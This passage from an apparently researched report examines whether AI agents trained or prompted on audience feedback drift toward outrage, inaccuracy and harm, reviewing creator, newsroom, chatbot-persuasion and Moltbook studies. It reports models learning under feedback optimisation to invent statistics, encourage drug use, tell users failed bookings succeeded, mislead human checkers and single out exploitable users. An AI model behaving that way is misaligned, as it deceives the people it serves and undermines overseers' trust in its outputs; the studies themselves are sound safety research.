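The share of posts on popular topics rose by about 13 percentage points more among participants than among non-participants. About half of this increase came from posts about the stock market, celebrities and salacious subjects. The quality of participants' posts also improved relative to that of non-participants' posts. Moderately popular bloggers changed most, and the effects seemed to last.

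This is stronger evidence of adaptation than anything from Facebook in 2018, because Sun and Zhu knew when the payments started and could compare bloggers on the same site. Chinese share prices were near a record high that autumn, but non-participants experienced the same boom. The main weakness is that bloggers opted in, so participants may already have been planning to seek a larger audience. The payments led them to write about what many people wanted to read. Some of that was sensational, but much of it was about shares and film stars.

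Advertising can lead creators away from popular topics. In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, Anna Kerkhof (2024) studied the effect of a YouTube rule that let videos of at least ten minutes carry more ad breaks. Creators whose videos were already nearly that long could reach the threshold more easily than those who made very short ones. Across about a million videos, the chance to show more ads made creators about 20 percentage points less likely to cover popular subjects.

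Kerkhof attributes this to viewers' dislike of advertisements. If a hundred channels cover the same video game, annoyed viewers can switch to another one, but the only channel about restoring old typewriters can show more advertisements before its viewers leave. Both groups moved toward the topics that earned them more money, which were crowded ones for the Chinese bloggers and less crowded ones for these YouTubers. An operator would therefore need to know how revenue depends on the number of competitors before predicting what an AI agent will post.

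Advertisers also dislike appearing beside some kinds of content, and YouTube withholds advertising from videos it considers unsuitable, which is known as demonetisation. *The Monetisation of Toxicity* (Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2024) found that YouTube videos with more toxic comments had higher engagement but less monetisation. A creator who wanted income might therefore avoid controversies that someone seeking comments would pursue. But the study compares videos at different levels of toxicity, so it can't show that losing money made any creator less provocative. Some creators with very toxic comment sections still earned money in many ways.

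Demonetising outrage doesn't necessarily make it unprofitable, because creators can earn money elsewhere. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (Hua, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2022) found links to outside sources of income, such as donations and merchandise, in 18% of videos by popular creators. Compared with similar channels, those with far-right or anti-feminist content used such sources more often and in greater variety. They may have turned to donations because YouTube cut off their advertising, or because they had unusually loyal fans.

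### X pays for attention

X, formerly Twitter, began sharing revenue with creators in 2023. The best recent evidence on whether payment made people post more outrage consists largely of X's statements about what creators were doing and the changes it made to stop them. If payment had that effect, accounts that joined the scheme should have changed more than similar accounts that didn't, but this evidence doesn't compare the two groups.

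The clearest example is X's payments for replies. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that about half of the spam in replies came from people gaming the scheme in Telegram groups, according to PPC Land's *X doubles creator revenue pool and offers 1M for top article*. X stopped paying for replies and based payments on how often paying subscribers saw a post in their main feed. If Bier is right, the payments increased the number of worthless replies. Some may have come from accounts that people created to earn the money, which would be composition change.

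In April 2026, X reduced payments to accounts that posted clickbait. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argues that X's own payment scheme had helped to reward such posts. A month earlier, X had announced that it would give more weight to readers in a creator's own region, because some accounts were seeking attention from the United States. Elon Musk, X's owner, paused that plan after creators objected, Roboin Blog (2026) reported. By August, X was winding down the payment scheme and planning a new one for original work, according to The Desk's *X.com to revamp revenue-sharing program for content creators* (2026).

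X's managers evidently believed that money was changing what people posted, and they had data that outsiders can't see. But spam, clickbait and a preference for American readers are different from outrage, and the company's statements don't show how much any one account changed.

A simple before-and-after study of paid accounts would be misleading. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the ranking code released in 2023 multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The larger audience might have changed what those accounts posted even if they had received no money. By the 2025 release, X had removed or disabled these boosts. A better study would compare accounts just above and just below the threshold for payment, since they would be similar in most other ways.

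Platforms can pay users for something other than engagement. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) examines a programme on the Chinese platform Weibo that pays people for adding corrections to other users' posts. A correction earns money only after it passes a review of its accuracy and relevance, and the user it corrects can appeal. An AI agent in such a programme would learn what the reviewers accept, which might differ from what is true.

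### Four newsrooms with the same dashboard

Journalists see some of the most detailed metrics of any creators. Many newsrooms use Chartbeat, a dashboard that shows how many people are reading each article at that moment. The sociologists Angèle Christin and Caitlin Petre spent years watching how journalists used it. Their fieldwork can't measure effects as precisely as Sun and Zhu's data, but it shows how people decide whether to follow a metric.

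For *Metrics at Work* (2020), Christin spent time at news websites in New York and Paris and conducted more than 100 interviews. The two main sites had similar goals and used the same software. In New York, editors paid close attention to traffic, but most writers ignored it and judged their work by what other journalists thought. In Paris, writers were often fixated on their traffic numbers, even though many journalists there criticised the pursuit of clicks.

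Christin traces the difference to how each country's journalists understand their profession. American journalism has long separated reporting from the business of selling newspapers, so writers in New York could see traffic as the editors' concern and feel they had done good work even when an article had few readers. French journalists put more weight on their role in public debate. To them, a large audience could mean that an article mattered, so they had a professional reason to care about clicks.

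In *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021), Petre compared two American newsrooms, the New York Times and the gossip and news publisher Gawker Media. Gawker ranked writers by traffic and displayed the results in the office. Its writers became competitive and anxious about their numbers. At the Times, managers restricted reporters' access to the dashboard. Editors could consult it, but the newsroom expected them to use their own news judgement to decide what was important.

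Three norms in these newsrooms weakened the connection between the number of clicks an article got and what its author wrote next. Journalists valued the respect of their peers above popularity, kept editorial decisions separate from commercial ones, and trusted an editor's judgement over a count of readers. The norms still allowed outrage, and a journalist could follow all three and write a furious article about corruption if colleagues thought it was important.

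Writers and creators weren't equally protected from the pressure of traffic. A New York writer could ignore traffic partly because an editor was watching it and choosing the headlines, whereas an independent YouTuber has to do the editor's job too. Gawker's writers were also professional journalists, but traffic was much harder for them to ignore because their employer had made it a public measure of success.

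Four newsrooms are too few to isolate the effect of norms. The Times had a prestigious brand and paying subscribers, while Gawker depended on advertising and so had a stronger financial reason to pursue clicks. New York and Paris also differ in their job markets and in how newspapers make money. Neither sociologist followed the same writers before and after a newsroom introduced the dashboard, so we can't tell from the fieldwork how much outrage the norms prevented. The fieldwork does show that seeing a metric doesn't by itself determine how someone responds to it.

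An operator could copy the arrangement at the Times by showing engagement counts to a human editor and hiding them from the model that writes the posts, although an AI agent won't worry about losing its colleagues' respect. This would fail if the editor kept asking for more posts like the most popular ones.

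## Experiments that trained or prompted AI models on audience feedback

Developers usually train AI models to be truthful and to refuse to write certain things. This training gives an AI agent some restraint ($\lambda$ in the earlier formula), as the wish to impress colleagues does for human creators. Researchers have tested how well this restraint holds when an audience rewards something else. Most used other AI models as the audience, because experiments on real people cost more and could harm the participants.

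### Twenty readers and two posts

*Moloch's Bargain* is the experiment that most resembles running a social media account for likes. El and Zou trained two small, freely available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the social media task, they gave a model a news article and prompted it to write a post about the article that would get the most likes while "staying faithful to the facts".

The model wrote two posts for each of 1,024 articles. Twenty readers simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then read both posts, wrote down their thoughts and chose which post they would like. Each reader had a short, often fictional biography. The paper's examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter, typecast actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

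El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept whichever of two posts most readers preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and fine-tuned the model to produce both. This is best-of-n selection with $n = 2$, followed by training so that the selection also affects later posts. Their other method, text feedback, did the same but also trained the model to predict what all 20 readers had thought of the two posts. A vote alone wouldn't show, for example, that a reader enjoyed a post's opening but found its ending preachy.

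The trained and untrained models then wrote posts about 1,024 new articles. Simulated readers compared the posts, and GPT-4o checked them for two kinds of harm. It counted a post as disinformation if the post contained a number or statistic that wasn't in the article, and as unsafe encouragement if the post promoted or glamorised dangerous or illegal acts.

| Model | Training | Contests won against untrained model | Posts with invented numbers | Posts encouraging unsafe acts |
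|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

After training on text feedback, Qwen's posts were more popular and nearly three times as likely to contain an invented number. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died.

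Llama's posts also became more popular, but they contained fewer invented numbers. The same articles, readers and training methods therefore had opposite effects on the two models' accuracy. Llama had been far less accurate to begin with, and after text feedback the two models had similar error rates of about 5%. Perhaps the readers' tastes moved both models toward the same style of post, one that comes with a certain number of errors.

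### Where the headline figures come from

El and Zou ran the same experiment with sales pitches for electronics and campaign speeches for candidates for Congress. According to the abstract they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. A 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

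Each gain is how many percentage points above 50% a trained model scored in contests with its untrained version. The experiments involved no actual purchases or votes.

Only the social media figures for gain and harm come from a single trained model. In the sales task, the 6.3-point gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which increased its deceptive pitches by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deceptive pitches came from Llama after text feedback. In the election task, the gain came from Llama after text feedback, while both harm figures came from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The harm remains when the figures come from the same model. The Llama model that gained 4.9 points wrote 26.2% more speeches with invented numbers and 8.5% more populist ones.

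Disinformation on social media rose by an average of 71% across both models and both methods, but this average combines a large rise for Qwen with a fall for Llama.

A large percentage increase can also reflect a small change in counts. Qwen's deceptive pitches rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but only from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15. Its share of contests won rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the increase in deception came with almost no gain in sales.

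El and Zou found a strong positive correlation between performance and harm in 8 of the 10 combinations of model and type of harm. But each correlation is based on only three points, one for the untrained model and one for each of its two trained versions, and three points often lie close to a line by chance.

None of the checks measured moral outrage, but the closest was the check for populism, which looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while both trained versions described the candidate as fighting an assault on it by the "radical progressive left". After rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's speeches that GPT-4o flagged as populist rose from 26.7% to 30.0%.

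If populism in speeches follows a bell curve, that rise is a shift of about 0.10 standard deviations. In the earlier model, one round of choosing between two drafts shifts the average by

$$h\,r\,m_2 = 0.56\,h\,r,$$

so $hr$ would be about 0.17. That's close to what the illustrative $r$ of 0.2 would give if most of each success carried over into later speeches. For Llama after text feedback, the same calculation gives about 0.11. These are the tastes of simulated voters, and El and Zou ran only one round, so we can't tell whether ten more would each have added as much.

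### The judge, the readers and a missing comparison

If disinformation is defined as any unsupported number, GPT-4o would flag a harmless rounding error but miss an invented quotation. People checked 20 posts for each type of harm. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 posts checked for invented numbers. GPT-4o did worse on unsafe encouragement, missing four of the ten posts that people considered unsafe.

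A bigger concern is how much the results vary by chance. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by their age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Qwen trained on text feedback again put invented numbers in 4.79% of its posts, but the untrained model did so in 2.70% instead of 1.66%, so the reported increase was 77% instead of 189%. The untrained model hadn't learned from either audience, so its rate presumably changed because it wrote a new set of posts.

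The paper's margins of error don't include this kind of variation, because they come from running the judge three times on the same posts. With the second audience, populism and deceptive pitches again rose on average, but invented numbers in speeches and unsafe encouragement didn't. El and Zou conclude that the effects on populism and deceptive pitches are robust and that the others depend more on how one describes the audience.

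Fine-tuning itself may also have caused some of the increase in invented numbers. Untrained Qwen put them in 1.66% of its posts. Readers chose between two posts at a time, so even if they had always preferred a post with an invented number, at most about 3.3% of the winners would have contained one. Yet after training on the winners, Qwen's rate was 3.97%, or 4.79% with text feedback. With about 1,000 posts, chance could explain the excess over 3.3%. But even 3.3% would require readers to prefer the post with the invented number every time, which is hard to believe because they couldn't see the article.

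El and Zou didn't train a model on randomly chosen posts, so their results don't show how much of the rise was unrelated to what readers liked. Some of it may have been unrelated, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary Reddit posts made models less truthful.

The simulated readers also had to like one of two posts, whereas real readers can scroll past both, correct a mistake in the comments or stop following the account. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might know the facts and punish made-up claims, and that a simulated audience might prefer text written in its own style.

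In the sales task, 38 real people evaluated one of the trained models by comparing Llama's pitches for 49 products before and after training on text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as the 55.9% among simulated customers. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about two dozen of them, so the result is less certain than the test indicates. Still, it suggests that simulated customers can predict which pitches people will prefer.

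GPT-4o flagged about 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as deceptive, so the 49 pairs probably included only one or two of them. Nearly all of the trained model's advantage must therefore have come from pitches that GPT-4o didn't flag, and the comparison doesn't show that people preferred deceptive pitches.

The same reasoning applies to Qwen's social media posts. Suppose every post with an invented number won its contest. The remaining 95.2% of posts must then have won

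$$\frac{57.5 - 4.8}{95.2} \approx 55.4\%$$

of theirs. An operator who rejected every post with an unsupported number could therefore have kept at least 5.4 of the 7.5 points that training gained. In this experiment, most of the popularity was available without the inaccuracy.

### Chatbots that persuade real people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about a political issue, typically for about nine minutes. The models argued for a position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

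The researchers' main training method was best-of-n selection with predicted feedback. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 replies (20 in the last experiment) and sent the one the reward model rated most persuasive.

With two versions of Llama that had no commercial safety or persuasion training, this selection moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy is small, given that the reward model could choose from a dozen replies at every turn.

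When the researchers instead fine-tuned the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion hardly changed. Fine-tuning on successful examples therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. The effect depends on how the examples compare with what the model would otherwise have written. These examples came from many different models, some of which were probably more accurate than the Llama models, while El and Zou's models learned from their own posts.

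Prompts had a larger effect on accuracy. The most persuasive prompt was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. With this prompt, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 with other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Participants responded to the amount of information a model gave, and false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. However, a model that gives more information apparently also makes more mistakes. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would make 22.1 claims per conversation and get 29.7% of them wrong, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% for the average chatbot they tested. That is between six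 and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

An AI agent could likewise become less accurate even if its audience doesn't prefer falsehoods. If readers like posts full of specific details, an agent that learns to add details will also add errors unless somebody checks the details.

Prompting the model to reframe its argument in terms of the listener's moral values persuaded people less than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. This is consistent with the Upworthy tests, in which moral language lowered clicks. But these participants were in a paid study and talking privately, so they had no reason to show friends which side they were on. Persuading somebody is also different from getting them to like or share a post.

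Selection did less to improve the more heavily trained commercial models. Choosing among 12 replies made them no more persuasive on average, and choosing among 20 added only 0.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to select from. The earlier best-of-n calculation measures change in standard deviations, so if a model's drafts vary half as much, selection will move it half as far. Commercial models that write in a uniform style may therefore drift more slowly under best-of-n selection, even if nobody has trained them to avoid outrage.

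Developers can change their models much more in a single update. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. An agent's operator might get a less truthful model without training on any feedback.

### Exaggerating the examples in a prompt

An agent that keeps its most popular posts in its prompt can learn without fine-tuning. Its next posts depend on how faithfully the model follows those examples, and many models appear to exaggerate them.

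In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues had six models imitate 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. They gave each model a person's profile and 30 of their tweets, and asked it to reply to a tweet that the person had also replied to. They then scored each reply for toxicity using the Perspective tool and ranked it against the person's 30 tweets.

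For nearly all the models, more than half the replies were more toxic than the typical example. The share would have been about half if the models had copied the general tone of the examples. The larger models from Mistral and DeepSeek consistently exceeded the typical example's toxicity, while Google's models often wrote replies at least as toxic as the worst of the 30 tweets.

The models exaggerated other habits too. About 13% of the real tweets contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, whereas a Mistral model used them in roughly half its replies. Some pro-Trump and pro-Harris hashtags were 10 to 15 times as common in a DeepSeek model's replies as in the real ones. When the DeepSeek model imitated politically neutral people, 71% of its replies were neutral if it was given only their political leaning, compared with 13% if it was given their tweets.

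The task might explain part of the overshoot in toxicity. The examples were ordinary political tweets, and people may be ruder when replying to somebody. About 5% of the real replies were toxic. When Nudo and colleagues compared the models with those replies, Google's models exceeded that level, but not all the others did.

Even so, examples clearly made the models more likely to write toxic text. All six rarely did so when given only a description of a person's politics. Including thirty tweets in the prompt was enough to change that, without any training or reward.

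This overshoot could produce drift even if the audience were indifferent. Suppose an agent writes posts that are angrier than 60% of the examples in its prompt, which is about 0.25 standard deviations above their average. If it replaces the examples with its own posts and overshoots by the same amount each time, its posts will be one standard deviation angrier after four rounds. Likes would add to the drift if angry posts got more of them. The study didn't feed any replies back into the prompts, so the overshoot might shrink after the first round.

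It also casts doubt on whether showing an agent many of its old posts would slow its drift. If the model exaggerates whatever stands out in those posts, they would push it further in the same direction. Choosing mild examples might help, though a model could presumably exaggerate mildness too.

### How long trained restraint lasts

El and Zou's models had one round of training and an audience that wasn't looking for anything harmful. In an earlier experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested more rounds and an audience that rewarded harm. They studied private conversations with a chatbot instead of public posts, and started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had trained to avoid harmful replies.

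Simulated users asked a chatbot for advice about drugs or theft, for help booking a trip, or for its opinion on politics, and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, let it talk to new users, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They had designed the users to reward bad behaviour. For example, a user who wanted to take drugs would approve if the chatbot encouraged them to.

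In most of these situations, the model behaved almost perfectly at the start. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that a failed booking had gone through. The larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice about their personal problems, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and give good advice to everyone else. An agent can't tailor a single post to each of its followers, but it could tailor its replies to their comments.

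Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year for evidence with real people. In that study, training on human ratings led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

A simple calculation shows how restraint that looks solid can fail after a few more rounds. Suppose a model breaks some rule in a fraction $p$ of its drafts, the audience always prefers a draft that breaks the rule, and fine-tuning makes the model copy the winners exactly. If each round keeps the best of $n$ drafts, then after $k$ rounds the fraction of drafts that break the rule is

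$$p_k = 1-(1-p)^{n^k}.$$

With two drafts per post, a model that starts by breaking the rule once in a thousand drafts will break it in 64% of drafts after ten rounds. A model that starts by breaking it once in a million drafts will reach about the same rate after twenty rounds. Making the model a thousand times more reliable at the start therefore delays this by only ten rounds, or by three rounds with ten drafts per post.

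These are worst cases, since real audiences rarely prefer the same thing every time. A model must also produce a violation before anyone can reward it, and each of El and Zou's models wrote only 2,048 posts for training. Selection therefore won't reinforce very rare behaviour if there are no intermediate steps between it and the model's normal behaviour.

Because outrage comes in degrees, a model that would never write a tirade may sometimes write a slightly more outraged post than usual. Once that becomes normal, a post with even more outrage becomes more likely. Williams and colleagues suggest that their training worked similarly, by picking up subtle differences between harmless replies that happened to raise the ratings.

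Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was under control.

Filtering the training data worked better, but unevenly. The researchers discarded conversations that GPT-4o mini classified as harmful. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in bad weather. In the conversations about drugs and politics, it learned clearly harmful behavior even though only borderline cases had passed the filter.

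For an agent that posts publicly, it would be safer to filter the posts as well as the training data, because a filter on posts can stop harmful content that the model has still learned to write, if the filter recognises it. Another option is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as Meta did with its advertising model. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which this kind of penalty reduced the harm from fine-tuning on bad examples but also made the model perform worse.

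An agent's trained restraint should last longest if its underlying model never changes and its prompt doesn't fill up with its own most popular posts, because its drafts then don't get angrier from one round to the next. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on those posts removes that protection, and how quickly the restraint fades depends mostly on what the audience rewards.

Companies that offer fine-tuning can reject training jobs. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on their campaign speeches, OpenAI's system flagged the job as unsafe and rejected it, though it accepted the jobs that used sales pitches and social media posts. Anyone who downloads a model like Llama or Qwen can fine-tune it without asking for approval.

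## AI systems already exposed to live feedback

Since January 2026, researchers have been able to watch huge numbers of AI agents post, collect votes and post again on Moltbook. The site works like Reddit, except that only AI agents may post, comment and vote, while people may only watch. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026.

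Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act on its owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's personality and rules in text files. At scheduled times, the software prompts the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook and work through it. The agent usually reads the feed and comments, and sometimes posts.

Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks tested whether votes changed what agents posted, and they reached opposite conclusions.

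### Two ways to look for adaptation

Both studies used the same language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then used these numbers to measure how similar posts were to one another or to a description of the agent.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, divided each agent's posts, in order, into groups of ten or so. In each group they picked out the 30% of posts with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the 30% with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next group of posts had moved closer to the winners and further from the losers:

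$$\text{Net Progress} = \Delta_{\text{losers}} - \Delta_{\text{winners}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in distance from one group of posts to the next. Suppose an agent's first ten posts are on average 0.20 from both its winners and its losers, and its next ten are 0.15 from the winners and 0.26 from the losers. Net Progress is then 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, so the agent has moved toward what won votes.

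To find out what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the scores within each group and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were almost identical, and both centred on zero. Comparing word sequences instead of meanings gave the same result, so agents weren't picking up the phrasing of their popular posts either.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,000 agents and concluded the opposite, that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identities. They took 9,214 agents that had a reasonably long persona description and at least three posts, including one with a positive score. For each agent, they compared how closely its posts matched the persona before and after its most upvoted post. After that post, 71% of the agents matched their persona less well, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

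Both results could be right, because an agent can move away from its persona without moving toward what won votes. For example, an agent described as an accountant might start posting about philosophy even if its accountancy posts were more popular. Only Net Progress measures adaptation as defined here.

### Was it the upvotes or the calendar?

Engagement on Moltbook collapsed soon after launch, which could also explain the *MoltNet* result. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* that the average post got 31.7 comments up to 6 February, 8.3 over the next three days and 1.7 in the week after that. If upvotes fell similarly, an agent active throughout would probably have had its most popular post early on, whatever it wrote. Comparing its posts before and after that peak would then largely mean comparing early posts with late ones.

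Later posts matched personas less well anyway. Feng and colleagues tracked agents over their first week and measured how similar everything each had written so far was to its persona. The average similarity was 0.509 after one day and 0.476 after seven. If agents were equally active every day, what they wrote after the first day averaged about 0.47, a fall of nearly 0.04. That is more than two-fifths as large as the fall around the peak post, although the weekly figures cover a different set of agents and include comments. One likely reason is that many agents began by introducing themselves, and an introduction resembles a persona.

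In early February, agents began to mint a Moltbook cryptocurrency by publishing short strings of code that claimed units of it. These posts make up 57% of the *MoltNet* data, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. Chen and colleagues counted only 57,113 posts that day, 89% of which the platform later deleted.

Minting posts are strings of code, which don't resemble anyone's persona. If their similarity to the typical persona is 0.1, which is a guess, and the similarity of agents' other posts stays at 0.345, minting posts would need to make up 36% of what agents published after their peak to account for the entire fall.

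Another of Feng and colleagues' results suggests that something like this happened. When they compared personas with the activity of randomly chosen other agents, the median similarity was 0.49, higher than the average for agents' own posts either before or after the peak. The comparison isn't exact, because most of the random sample was comments. But ordinary posts that had only drifted off topic should hardly be less similar to their author's persona than another agent's writing is.

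Agents with higher-scoring peaks drifted more. This looks like an effect of reward, but timing could also explain it, because the highest scores were probably easiest to get in the busy first days, and agents that peaked then would have had the most time to drift afterwards. Feng and colleagues could test these explanations by removing the minting posts and repeating the comparison around a randomly chosen post instead of the peak, but they report neither check.

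They also found that the most popular agents published about 60% of their posts after the peak, and took this as a sign that upvotes encourage posting. But an early peak would produce the same figure, because it leaves more time for later posts.

The evidence against adaptation is better controlled but could have missed some learning. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that 54% of posts got no upvotes, so in a typical group of ten, the three "losers" would be chosen arbitrarily from about five posts with the same score. Similarity of meaning also depends heavily on subject, so this measure might barely register a shift towards angrier posts about the same thing.

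A longer study also found little adaptation. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 Moltbook communities for up to 18 weeks. Posts within the smaller, more specialised communities grew more alike, but agents that stayed for a long time didn't significantly change how they wrote. The communities changed because newcomers already wrote like the existing members, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. A researcher who looked only at each community's average could easily have mistaken this composition change for learning.

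### Why votes mattered so little

Moltbook's agents had little reason to seek votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no reward for taking part. The site's instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the checklist included commenting and not, at first, upvoting. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, and 97% of comments never got an upvote.

Researchers who deployed their own agents gave similarly neutral instructions. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. They told the agents to "engage" but did not tell them to win votes. The personality file had the largest effect on behaviour. Of two agents using the same AI model, one designed as an explainer averaged 261 words per post or comment, while one designed as a terse oracle averaged 9.

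*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one exception, a prominent agent whose profile described it as "speedrunning Moltbook karma". Karma is the site's running total of votes. An average over all agents would be a poor guide to how an agent with that goal behaves.

An agent also has to remember its results to learn from them. OpenClaw agents can keep notes in a memory file, but these usually don't contain a full history (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026, *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*). If an agent has no record of last week's scores, its next post can't reflect them, so $h$, the share of a success that carries over, would be close to zero.

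Even an agent that remembered its scores would have found them hard to interpret. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no relationship between upvotes and a post's length or whether it contained a link. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, posts closer to the community's average scored higher, but the score plus one was only about 3% higher for a post 0.1 closer on the similarity scale. Subject may matter more, since *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) reports that philosophical posts got 1.6 times as many upvotes as others, in a sample of 357.

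Comments gave a different signal from upvotes. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) estimates that a post with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes. Some provocative agents had negative karma but averaged 63 comments per post, well above the site's average. An agent that measured success by comments rather than upvotes might therefore have learned to provoke.

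Agents responded much more readily to rules than to votes. When Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions per agent fell from 33 to 4. A ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community reduced such posts there by 83%. But after Moltbook introduced a test for new posts and loosened its rules on following other agents, the share of cryptocurrency posts in that community rebounded to 53%, higher than before the ban.

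All these votes came from other agents. Even if an agent did respond to them, that wouldn't show how it would respond to a human audience, which might have different tastes.

### People behind the agents

Some of what looks like agent behaviour came from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate the two by the timing of posts. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post disrupts that pattern. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, while 54.8% had the irregular timing that Li attributes to human influence.

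Li also traced six episodes that made headlines, such as agents founding a religion and calling for the end of humanity. None clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that posted irregularly, and Moltbook's design prompted another.

Irregular timing is imperfect evidence that a human is directing an agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents were also irregular, but they often acted less than a second apart, which suggests scripts that run in bursts. Li's method has better support from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours. Owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand, and irregular accounts made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, far above their usual share.

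*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past Moltbook's checks to run large spam campaigns. Human involvement complicates any study of adaptation on the site. If an owner sees a post fail and rewrites the agent's personality file, the account has adapted to votes through the owner's learning rather than the agent's.

### Hostility among agents

Moltbook posts contained very little outrage for votes to reward. *The Moltbook Files* found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 of about 230,000 posts (0.03%) from the site's first 12 days. It suggests that this reflects the models' training to avoid hostile language. Hostility still spread within conversations. In the *MoltNet* data, 13.7% of comments on hostile posts attacked another agent, compared with 3.6% on ordinary posts.

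Agents were more often toxic on Chirper.ai, an older network for AI agents that resembles X. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. Each agent had a memory of its past posts and actions. About 31% of the agents had posted something toxic at least once.

Agents that sometimes posted toxic content got more engagement on average than the rest. Toxicity may not be the reason, because these agents may differ in other ways, such as in how dramatic their personas are. When Hashemi and Macy compared posts by the same agent, non-toxic posts got slightly more engagement for 80% of the toxic agents, while toxic posts got far more for the other 20%.

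Here $r$, how strongly engagement rewards toxicity, was slightly negative for most of these agents and strongly positive for a minority. If all of them had tried to maximise engagement, most would have become a little more polite and the minority much more toxic. An operator who kept only the most successful accounts might end up with that minority. Hashemi and Macy didn't test whether agents changed after a toxic post did well. Their engagement score also added views to likes and comments, so it partly reflects how many agents saw a post.

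Chirper's agents may have learned from one another instead. Their posts moved away from their original personas over time, and connected agents grew more alike over a year. Connected agents that started with no persona also grew more alike, so fading personas can't fully explain the change. Imitation could explain it, but so could a drift toward the same style among all agents on the site.

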